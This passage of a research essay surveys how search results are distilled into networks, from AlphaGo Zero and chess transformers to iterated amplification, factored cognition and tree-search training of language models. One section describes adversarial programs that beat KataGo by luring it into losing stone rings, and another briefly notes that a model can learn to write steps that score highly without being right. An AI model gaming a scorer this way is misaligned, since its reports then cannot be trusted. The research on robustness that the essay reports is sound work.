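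The Hex experiment partly explains this. A network can match a fixed search, but AlphaGo Zero's search improves whenever the network does, which gives the network a stronger search to match. Some calculations may also be hard to fit into one pass through the layers. In a Go ladder, one player keeps threatening capture and the other keeps escaping, in a series of forced moves that can cross the whole board. Beginners learn about ladders in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in training. According to Forethought, the network plateaued at the end of the run and could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting its own search.

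### Buying strength in training or in play

The plateau could mean that a single pass can't do better, or only that more training would have taken a lot of compute. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how training and search substitute for each other. He trained about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using AlphaZero, DeepMind's extension of the method to chess and shogi (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). He then had saved copies of the networks play using searches of 1 to 512 positions.

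In 9×9 Hex, ten times as much training computation reduced the search computation needed for the same strength by a factor of about fifteen. A hundred times as much training would therefore reduce it by a factor of about 225. This trade-off held down to a search of one position, which amounts to using the network alone. On this board the network alone can fully match the network with search, because the best programs already played perfectly and search can't improve on perfect play.

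Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, since search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. His rate is closer to even than he expected. It also leaves out how often the program will play, which matters because the network is trained once but search uses compute on every move.

If the same rate held in Go, replacing AlphaGo Zero's 20,000-fold search would take about 4,500 times its training computation. The new network would then match the old program without needing search, though adding search would make it stronger still. This estimate extrapolates a long way from a small board. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that ratings also rise with the logarithm of training computation in Connect Four and Pentago. That makes a regular trade-off between training and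 search plausible in other games, but gives no reason to expect the same rate.

Part of AlphaGo Zero's gap may come from its design. Extrapolating from Connect Four and Pentago, *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) suggests that networks up to a hundred times larger could have reached a higher rating in the same training time. But developers have a reason to keep a network small, because a faster network lets the program search more positions when it has, say, five seconds per move. A network designed for use with search therefore isn't the best test of how much a single pass can do.

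### Chess without search

A direct test is to train a large network on a strong engine's evaluations and never let it search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, the leading chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion examples and would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the program uses the network to rate each legal move and plays the one with the highest rating.

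They also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same kind. The tournament's ratings are not comparable with those for Go.

| Program | Policy only | Value only | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The largest transformer, with 270 million weights, reached an Elo rating of 2,299, while its teacher, Stockfish, reached 2,711. With that gap, the Elo formula gives the student an expected score of 8.5% against the teacher. The student solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with search (95.6%). Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data, so it must have learned a method that works on new positions, though a less accurate one than Stockfish's.

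The transformer reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, people resign lost games while programs play on, and programs exploit the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively. The network also had some help in these games. In a won position, it may rate several moves at nearly 100% and switch between different ways of winning, because it has no memory of its earlier plan. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, the developers checked them with Stockfish and, if Stockfish confirmed the result, let it choose among the five.

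Although described as playing "without search", the program does search one move deep, since it compares about 30 moves with a forward pass for each. In tests with a smaller network, predicting the best move directly solved 65.7% of puzzles, while rating every move solved 83.3%. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of training data, since rating every move gives about 30 examples per position instead of one. The large transformer still needs a lot of computation despite searching so little. Ruoss and colleagues call their models too slow for practical use and expect them to do badly in tournaments with limited computation.

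Larger networks did better throughout. With the number of weights fixed, adding layers helped only up to about 16. Ruoss and colleagues couldn't tell whether closing the gap to Stockfish would take more scale or a different design. Design clearly makes some difference, because the Leela team's transformer, described in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), plays better than theirs at a similar size and with less computation. It can recognise a fortress, a defensive setup that holds a draw however long the stronger side tries. Establishing that a position is a fortress usually takes deep search. Other researchers have looked inside an earlier Leela network for signs that it looks ahead within a single pass.

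### Blind spots that survive the search

Ratings average over the opponents and positions a program happens to face, so they are a poor measure of its worst-case play. A network that has absorbed a search may also have absorbed the search's blind spots. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such blind spots in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by a loop like AlphaGo Zero's. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but could not read the network's weights.

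The first adversary got KataGo's network to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against the network alone, which plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained another adversary, which got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group and then captured the whole ring. This adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the network alone. It won 95.7% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Against the version without the hand-written rule, it still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

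The adversary isn't good at Go. Amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo, which beats amateurs. This cycle violates the Elo assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C. The figure of 1 in 211,000 depends on the same assumption, so it describes ordinary play and not play against an opponent who has studied the program.

More search helps, but slowly, probably because the search relies on the network's own value estimates. If the network rates a doomed ring of stones as safe, every branch scores well until the search reads far enough to reach the capture. Training on game results should correct this mistake, but only if the games contain it. When both sides share the blind spot, neither tries to exploit it, so it rarely decides a game.

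KataGo's developer began adding positions with such rings to its training in December 2022, and the updated program stopped losing to the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. They trained the adversary further, and it won 65% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. The developer added those positions too, but another adversary then won 56% against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 positions per move. A different adversary won 91% against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move, using a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

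They also repeated the defence over nine rounds, each time training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained against. The last adversary still won 42% of games against the last KataGo at 65,536 positions. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train that KataGo, won 81% at 512 positions. The defence made attacks at deep search require more computation but did not stop them. Most of these attacks used the same ring with a different shape. People find all of these shapes about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea.

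Finally, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer and trained it to professional level, but it also lost to ring attacks. That makes self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only against itself has little reason to explore strategies it would not choose. The result is discouraging for Christiano's hope of finding a student's failures before it is in use. In Go, failures were easy to find and each one could be fixed, but more remained after nine rounds.

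### Why games are the favourable case

AlphaGo Zero uses the rules of Go to determine the legal moves and the exact position that follows each one, so every line it searches could occur in a real game. Most planning relies instead on guesses about what an action will lead to, and a search over wrong guesses will favour whichever plan benefits most from the errors. Tree search with a language model also requires deciding what counts as a move.

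A game also ends with an undisputed winner, while H's advice on the flood wall has no such result. The town might learn after fifty years whether the wall was worth its price, but it would never learn how residents would have felt about the option it didn't choose.

Games also take almost no computing time to play. Jones trained a network to play 9×9 Hex perfectly in under three hours on one consumer graphics card, and could run about a thousand evaluation games per second. A person playing AlphaGo Zero's 29 million training games at an hour each would need more than 3,000 years without a break. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go is also a favourable case for robustness, because an opponent can only place stones or pass, and defending against attacks need not make a program worse at ordinary play.

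## Amplification without a reward signal

Without a final score, the loop can learn only from how its overseer breaks up questions and combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues tested in 2018 whether that is enough. They chose small problems with known answers so they could measure the result, but kept those answers out of the training. They call the student X and the overseer H. As in the flood-wall example, H asks copies of X a few smaller questions and combines the replies, and X then learns to give the combined answer directly.

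A hand-coded program, rather than a person, played H because the experiment tested the training and not the overseer. X starts with random weights, and its training targets depend on its own answers, so the loop could easily have reinforced the meaningless answers it gave early on.

### Each level from the one below

Sixty-four people sit in 64 numbered chairs. A list tells the person in each chair which chair to move to next, and no two people are sent to the same one. Everyone moves at once, repeatedly, using the same list. Where will the person who starts in chair 5 be after 40 moves? Mathematicians call such a list a permutation, σ, and write the answer as σ⁴⁰(5).

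H can look up a single move in the list and always gets the right answer. For longer journeys it uses two rules:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To find where chair 5 leads after 40 moves, H asks X where it leads after 20. If X answers chair 31, H asks where chair 31 leads after 20 moves and gives X's reply as its own answer. An odd number of moves needs one more look-up at the end.

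At first X answers at random, so H's answer about 40 moves is worthless. But H can answer questions about 2 or 3 moves correctly from the list alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then handle 4 to 7 moves by asking X about 2 or 3, and the next levels cover 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63. By the fifth level, X gives the chair after 40 moves directly. Working that out from the list alone would take 40 look-ups, but training never builds the whole tree, because H splits each question only once.

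Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers sampled questions with help from X, and the program records every subquestion and every final answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate H.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with help from X.
4. X learns to reproduce those answers directly.

H′ saves the overseer's time. It needs few examples, since it learns only how to split questions and combine answers. But it has to keep learning because the replies it receives change as X improves.

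The other four tasks work in a similar way. The last column gives the number of times the training consulted the real H.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Where does x lead after k moves? | Two journeys of half the length | 7,000 |
| Assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from other variables? | The value of each variable in its definition | 6,000 |
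| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern with blanks? | The same sum with the first blank set to 0, then to 1 | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y along one-way links? | The first point on the way, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of linked points containing x? | A point on the way to the labelled one, then that point's label | 20,000 |

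The shortest-path task splits less neatly than it appears to in the table. To find the first point on the way from x to y, H asks X that same question. For a second candidate, H either asks again or picks a random neighbour of x. It then checks that both candidates are next to x and, if so, uses X's distance estimates to choose between them. The question never gets smaller, so it fails the condition under which HCH has a single meaning. In effect, H runs a small search and X learns its output, much as in AlphaZero, except that no game result corrects the estimates.

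### What the experiments found

X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as an identical model trained on correct answers. The second model needed tens of millions of labelled examples, compared with the 6,000 to 24,000 queries in the table. X also trained on a huge number of examples, but H′ produced them. The method therefore saves human work but not computation. Producing one target takes 3 to 10 calls to both X and H′, and X trains on each target about ten times, so the total computation per question roughly doubles.

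Christiano and colleagues found that X was always slightly less accurate than the team it copied, and that the team at each level was slightly less accurate than X one level down. These errors could have built up from level to level, as spoiled answers did in the earlier example without voting. But the team's answers about 2 or 3 moves quickly became almost perfect, so the higher levels had reliable answers to use.

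The set-up helped in several ways. Every chain of subquestions could draw on the list of chairs, which was certain to be right, whereas a town deciding on a flood wall has few facts that firm. H could often tell when replies contradicted each other, and it then returned a question mark instead of a guess. The problems also started at 8 chairs and grew towards 64 whenever X matched 85% of its targets, though the model trained on correct answers also had this gradual increase.

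Christiano and colleagues point out most of the limits themselves. The experiments give no evidence on whether people can split interesting questions, or whether a model could learn the messier ways people would split them. The training questions also already included every subquestion H would ask. For a real task, someone would have to make sure that training covers subquestions such as the price of a metre of flood wall, as well as the town's request for advice. And X learned by imitation, but they expect many important uses to need the approval version.

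### What the student keeps

The trained X answers without using subquestions, and nothing in the training makes it follow H's method internally. Christiano and colleagues expect that it generally won't. For example, X might compute where all 64 chairs lead after two moves, then after four, and use the results for every question about that list. They consider this an advantage, because solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than solving it as a whole. But H's way of splitting the question was the only thing the overseer contributed, and X may not use it. The experiments compared answers, so they could not show which method X used.

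Some trees may be impossible to distill into a single call. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) uses multiplication as an example. A model that knows its times tables can find 384 × 19 by splitting it into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and splitting those again. In principle, the loop could train the model to multiply ever larger numbers in one call, but a small network with a simple architecture can't learn to do this for large numbers, even from correct answers. The number of calls in a tree can also grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and no method can compress every such tree into one call. When a tree can't be compressed, the student can only approximate its result, as AlphaZero's network does.

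Evans and colleagues proposed three follow-up projects. The first would apply the loop to school mathematics, where a model might find the slope of a curve by simplifying the formula, then differentiating it, then putting in a number. They doubted that people's usual methods would split such problems in the most useful way, so experts would need training in how to split them. The second would train networks on the internal steps of ordinary computer programs. The third would allow for imperfect distillation by letting the model answer a question directly when it could and split it when it couldn't. As of mid-2019, they were not working on any of these projects, and they knew of no other published implementation of IDA and no published work on tasks in ordinary language.

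### Can people do it?

Christiano and colleagues argue that the standard for real questions is low, because a team of ten copies gives the student something to learn even if it does only 10% better than one copy. The copies can also work one after another, and they have no office politics. Companies and governments outperform individuals even without these advantages. But people in a company usually know what the whole project is for and have years to learn their jobs, while the scheme needs work from people who know almost nothing beyond the question they are given.

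The research organisation Ought studied whether people can work this way, under the name "factored cognition". In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In most sessions, participants answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each person saw one small piece of the work at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could pass smaller questions to others. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few (Ought, 2018). Ought judged the method "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and thought the sessions had probably not reached the difficult part.

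*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a second experiment, in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on 40 mathematical puzzles in ten-minute turns, each continuing from the previous person's notes and code. They solved 4 of the puzzles. By Ought's count they took 281 turns, an average of about 70 minutes per puzzle, while one player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes. But the turns were unevenly spread, and 15 of the puzzles had fewer than five.

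The longest chain had 41 players and failed at least partly because nobody corrected one wrong line of code. Finding a mistake like that requires understanding both the puzzle and the program, and nobody had time for both. Other work was easy to hand off. One participant recalled a problem that needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could write in ten minutes without knowing what it was for. Goldhaber later wrote that the experiment was weak evidence on the larger question, because the puzzles, the teams or the software might each have caused the failure.

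Comparing the chain with one person who has an hour is also a stricter test than amplification requires. The loop can make progress if many ten-minute workers do better than one, as they did on four problems that each take a person working alone at least 20 minutes. The stricter comparison matters for Yudkowsky's doubt about how far decomposition can go.

In Ought's next experiment, people checked an argument instead of solving a problem. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations against the claim. Judges who had not read the review each rated single steps of the argument, and the claim passed only if every step passed.

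Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, Ought (2020) classified 69% of the claims correctly, accepting 10 of the 24 true ones and one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose the cut-off points after seeing the results, and other choices gave between 55% and 67%. The judges disagreed widely about the same step. Ought could not tell whether two levels worked better than one, which scored 65%, although Christiano's scheme depends on deeper trees working better.

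The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", so a judge who saw only those words could reasonably accept the claim. The full review showed that the characters were immature adults, since one had finished college, but this evidence was scattered and no short quotation contained it. In another case, the supporting claims looked convincing but left out the one point that mattered, and the second expert could not say so because the rules allowed only quotations. Ought hoped that larger trees and freer objections would fix such errors, but had not tried them.

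OpenAI applied a similar idea to whole books in 2021. Its model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, until it had a summary of the book. A person could judge each small summary without reading the whole book. The developers chose in advance how to split the work, and the model never learned to summarise a new book without going through every level. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) mentions this approach as a method for one kind of task. The paper also criticises systems that repeatedly summarise their own working text, because these assume that some early details can safely disappear, and the scattered evidence in the film review is the kind of detail they would lose.

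### Language models that split the work

Language models have since taken the place of the hurried people, and they make it easy to repeat a step many times. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, along with the current position, the previous move and the general strategy. For each move, the program collected answers until one led every other by three votes, and it solved the whole puzzle without an error.

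If one call is right with probability p, and there is only one plausible wrong answer, a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If a single call is wrong once in a thousand moves, a run without voting has practically no chance of completing the million moves without an error. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance of a perfect run to 99.9%. If calls are wrong once in a hundred moves, a lead of three gives only a 34% chance, but a lead of four gives 98.9%. This voting is Christiano's reliability amplification, and on this task it works as the arithmetic predicts.

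Voting still can't help where the most likely answer is wrong. Some moves were harder than others for no clear reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by throwing away answers that were badly formatted or unusually long. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten.

However, these calls did not have to discover anything, unlike Yudkowsky's workers, who had to invent a method that needs calculus. The prompt contained the strategy, and the designers had decided what counted as a step. Meyerson and colleagues say that they tested execution, not insight, and they leave open whether there are important problems that can't be split this finely. The system also amplifies without distilling, so another tower of the same size would again take more than three million calls.

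The recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues determine how to split their own input. A program stores the user's text outside the model, and the model writes code to read parts of it and to call itself, or a smaller model, on those parts. On a test that requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 58 when it could call GPT-5-mini, and 76 when those calls could make further calls, up to three levels deep.

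Some of the improvement comes from storing the text outside the model's context rather than from splitting the question. On questions about large collections of code, the open model Qwen3-Coder got 66% right when it could not call itself, compared with 44% to 56% when it could. Adding more levels of calls can also do harm. Qwen3-Coder often made errors in the code it wrote, and deeper calls spread them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeats the experiments with two other models, reports redundant calls and runaway growth in token use.

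Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on long reasoning problems with connected parts. The test separates the ability to answer subquestions from the ability to choose them. They ran the model alone, with calls to itself, and with both those calls and hints on how to split the problems.

| Percentage solved | Alone | With calls to itself | With calls and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
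| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| All problems | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did much worse when it had to split the problem itself, and better than before once it had hints. It could answer the subquestions but couldn't choose them on its own. In the 2018 experiments, the hand-coded H chose the subquestions.

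Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a much larger model working in this way. The median improvement over four tests was 28%, and the small model ran more than three times faster because it made fewer mistakes. It learned to split questions better but still has to split them each time, so in the terms of the 2018 paper, this trains H′ but not X.

Training can go further by using the whole record of such work, which again raises the problem of what the student keeps. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a model that pauses when it reaches a subproblem, solves it in a separate text, and brings back only the answer. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model on the same runs. One saw only the text of the current subproblem, and the other saw everything written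 so far, as in an ordinary chain of thought.

The model that saw everything needed more examples but eventually matched the other's accuracy on problems like those in training. Its accuracy collapsed on runs only modestly longer, while the other model stayed accurate. The extra text had allowed a shortcut. For example, if the result of an inner step usually happened to equal the final answer, the model could learn to copy that result without computing the answer. Yang and colleagues prove that a model can handle complete runs of a familiar kind perfectly and still fail when given only a subproblem from one of those runs. Christiano and colleagues tested X on problems of the same kinds and sizes as its training problems, so their results can't rule out that X had also learned a shortcut.

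## Language models trained on the results of search

Some tasks for language models have results as clear as those of a game. In the number puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers by ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. With the numbers 3, 4, 7 and 10 and the target 58, one solution is 7 × 10 − 3 × 4. Finding a solution takes trial and error, but a program can check it at once. Programs can also check answers to mathematics problems with numerical answers and coding problems with tests, so most attempts to apply AlphaGo Zero's loop to language models have used tasks like these.

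### Keeping the solutions that pass

In the simplest version, which uses no tree search, the developer samples many solutions to each problem, keeps those that a checker accepts, trains the model on them, and repeats the process with the improved model. STaR, a method from 2022, did this with short chains of thought. When the model failed on a question, STaR gave it the right answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to that answer, and trained the model on the result as though it had been written without the hint. However, a model that knows the answer can write reasoning that reaches it without justifying it. ReST-EM, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023, used no hints and drew more samples instead.

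This is expert iteration with a very crude search. Suppose the model solves the Countdown puzzle in one attempt out of 100. In 100 attempts, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one solution, and training on that solution makes the model more likely to produce it in the next round. A majority vote over the same attempts would instead reinforce the most common wrong answer. But if the model solves a puzzle only once in a million attempts, 100 attempts have about a one in 10,000 chance of producing a solution to train on.

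Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is nearly the same procedure. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes solution y, and let r(y) be 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. Training tries to raise the average reward, Σ π(y) r(y), and the direction in which to change the weights is the average, over the model's own samples, of

r(y) ∇ log π(y).

The term ∇ log π(y) is the direction of change in the weights that makes y more probable, and ordinary training on y follows the same direction. Wrong solutions have r = 0, so they add nothing to the update. One small step of reinforcement learning is therefore equivalent to one small step of training on the accepted solutions.

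In practice, reinforcement learning draws fresh samples after each small update, while STaR and ReST-EM collect a large batch per round. Reinforcement learning also usually subtracts a baseline from each attempt's reward, such as the average reward on the problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get a weight of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training then makes the wrong ones less likely as well as making the right ones more likely. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

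In *DeepSearch*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) continued training a small reasoning model that had already had 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Another 1,875 steps, which took 1,883 GPU hours, raised its average on six mathematics tests from 61.70% to only 62.02%. They attribute the slowdown to the sampling, which keeps returning to familiar solutions and seldom reaches new ones.

### Credit for individual steps

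Training that checks only the final answer gives every step of a solution the same credit. If a model starts well and then makes a mistake, training discourages both the good start and the mistake. Tree search can separate them because it makes several attempts from the same beginning and compares how they end.

Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, use a simple measure. The value V of a step is the share of the attempts passing through it that end in a right answer. The step's reward adds two comparisons, one with the average over all attempts and one with the step before it:

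R = (V − V of all attempts) + (V − V of the previous step).

When several attempts share a step, R is divided by the square root of the number of attempts, so that early steps don't count too heavily. For example, if the model makes eight attempts at a Countdown puzzle and all of them share the first step, R for that step is divided by √8, or about 2.8.

| Step | Right attempts | V | R | R after division |
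|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10 = 70 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| … then 3 × 4 = 12 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | +0.75 | +0.53 |
| … then 70 − 3 = 67 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.18 |
| 7 + 10 = 17 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| … then "this won't reach 58, start again" | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | +0.25 | +0.18 |
| … then 17 × 3 = 51 | 0 of 2 | 0.00 | −0.75 | −0.53 |

Subtracting 3 from 70 and starting again are both steps that lead to a right answer half the time. Training discourages the subtraction because the solution was more likely to succeed before that step, and encourages starting again because the solution was less likely to succeed before it. Reinforcement learning on whole solutions would need many more attempts to find this difference.

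The estimates are rough, however. If only two attempts pass through a step that succeeds half the time, it will look perfect in a quarter of cases and worthless in another quarter. By comparison, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each training move.

### Why text is harder to search than a board

In chess, a program can list about 30 legal moves and consider each of them. A step in a written solution might be 20 tokens long, and with only two reasonable choices for each token, there are about a million ways to write it. A program searching over written solutions can therefore compare only the few steps it samples, and it can't choose a good step if none of the samples is good.

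Generating text one step at a time is also slow. Hou and colleagues found that, for the same number of generated tokens, ordinary Monte Carlo tree search reached a right answer on fewer problems than independent sampling did. In their own method, the model first writes six complete solutions. The program then finds the two tokens in each solution where the model was least certain, and the model writes two new endings from each of those points. This produces 30 solutions with about as many generated tokens as 16 separate ones, because the new endings reuse the text before them.

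Many of the branches in a text tree repeat one another. "7 × 10 = 70" and "multiply 10 by 7 to get 70" are the same idea, but a search program normally counts them as separate moves. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, show how this misleads UCT, a common rule for choosing the next branch. UCT adds to each branch's average value a bonus proportional to

√(log(N + 1) / n),

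where N is the number of visits to the position and n the number to the branch. If the search has tried the first wording eight times, the second once, and a different opening, 10 − 4 = 6, once, the first wording has a bonus of 0.55 and the other two have 1.55 each. The search is as eager to try the old idea in new words as to try the new idea. If the two wordings shared a count of nine, their bonus would be 0.52, and the new opening would stand out. In a simplified model, Zhang and colleagues prove that when every inferior approach has m equivalent wordings, separate counts eventually waste m times as much reward as shared ones.

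A program can't easily tell which wordings are equivalent, so this one estimates familiarity instead. Each time the search reaches a piece of text, the program draws a random list of +1s and −1s and trains a small added network to predict the list from the model's internal activations. Because the lists are random, the best prediction for text seen n times is the average of its n lists. As n grows, the +1s and −1s increasingly cancel out, and the average square of the numbers in the prediction is about 1/n, so a prediction near zero marks familiar text. Similar ideas tend to produce similar activations, so they receive similar predictions and in effect share a count. The measured sharing was modest. After 16 updates on one branch, the estimated count rose by 5.5% for other branches with the same approach and fell by 3.2% for branches with a different one.

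The search also needs an estimate of how promising an unfinished solution is. Some early systems asked the language model for one, but *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Wan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) points out that this fails when the model lacks enough knowledge of the subject. Developers can train a separate model to score steps, but a student may then learn to write steps that get high scores without being right. TreeRL and DeepSearch avoid both problems by completing the solutions and checking the answers. This requires known answers, which are available in training but not when a user asks a new question.

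Zhang and colleagues use agreement as a substitute at that point, rewarding branches that end in the most common answer. They tried this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, before its reinforcement learning, and the search lowered its average score on five mathematics competitions from 30.5% to 27.4%.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had difficulty with tree search when it developed R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek reported that it was hard to keep improving a model through its own search. Hou and colleagues add that using a model to score steps barely improved reinforcement learning. DeepSeek succeeded by rewarding complete solutions instead.

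The failure may have had a narrower cause. Finbarr Timbers suggested that DeepSeek chose the wrong search rule, according to a passage by the programmer Ayush Tambde quoted on the blog aggregator Feedbagel. DeepSeek's rule, UCT, ignores the probability the model assigns to each step, whereas AlphaGo Zero's rule multiplies its exploration bonus by that probability. These probabilities are useful for guiding the search when there are so many possible steps. But a search that samples its steps from the model already favours likely ones, so changing the rule might matter less than it would in Go.

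Formal mathematics shares much of what makes games easy to search. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system described in *Nature* in 2025, writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean shows exactly what remains to be proved after each step, rejects invalid steps, and confirms when the proof is complete, so the search has definite positions and a definite win. Together with a separate geometry program, AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The number of possible steps is still unlimited, and somebody has to translate each problem into Lean. rStar-Math, a 2025 method for small models, used a much weaker check. Its model wrote Python code alongside each step, and the search dropped steps whose code failed to run, but code that runs can still be based on a wrong idea.

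### Is the search worth its cost?

Training on search is worthwhile only if it beats ordinary training that uses the same amount of computation. Two experiments bear on this, besides the three already introduced. In the blog post *Tree Search Distillation for Language Models Using PPO* (2026), Tambde, who posts as at2005, adapted AlphaZero's loop to a small language model. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained AlphaZero-like programs on four simple board games, turned records of their searches into short explanations of why one move was better than another, and trained language models on these explanations. They then tested the language models on mathematics.

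In the table below, every model answers without a tree search.

| Experiment | Model and test | Trained without search | Trained on search | What the comparison holds equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model, six mathematics tests | 61.78% | 62.95% | Processor hours of added training |
| Hou and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-14B, five mathematics tests and one coding test | 41.6% | 44.5% | Tokens generated in training |
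| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, five mathematics competitions | 21.63% | 24.25% | Starting model and training problems |
| Tambde | Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Countdown with four numbers | 8.4% | 11.3% | Starting model and task, but not computation |
| Molfetta and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, six mathematics tests | 33.9% | 36.6% | Number of training steps |

Only Wu and colleagues compare search with ordinary training at nearly equal computation. DeepSearch used 330 processor hours and ordinary training used 326. From a starting score of 61.70%, search gained 1.25 points and ordinary training gained 0.08. To save computation, DeepSearch searches only on problems that the model solves less than a quarter of the time, and it stores the solutions it finds. Wu and colleagues also claim that the method is 72 times as efficient as earlier training, but that figure compares the 330 hours with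 the 24,000 hours used to train the starting model, and DeepSearch needed both.

The gain also depends on details of the method. Wu and colleagues' first version scored 60.27%, lower than the model they began with. They reached the final score after five further changes, each tested on the same six benchmarks, so some of the changes may have suited those benchmarks in particular. When a search finds no right solution, DeepSearch trains the model away from the wrong solution it was most confident in. When Wu and colleagues picked a wrong solution at random instead, the score was 62.09%, barely above ordinary training's best score of 62.08%, which took about 2.4 times as much computation as DeepSearch. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from correcting confident mistakes, which fits the earlier finding that errors shared by many questions do the most harm.

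Hou and colleagues matched the number of tokens generated with and without the tree, but each update used 480 solutions with it and 256 without it, so the tree version used more computation to change the weights, as they acknowledge. The tree version's advantage was 2.9 points for Qwen-2.5-14B, 2.1 for another company's 9-billion-weight model, and 1.3 for a model that had already learned from R1. The largest gain for Qwen-2.5-14B was 5.8 points on the 2024 AIME, an American competition, which amounts to fewer than two of the test's 30 problems.

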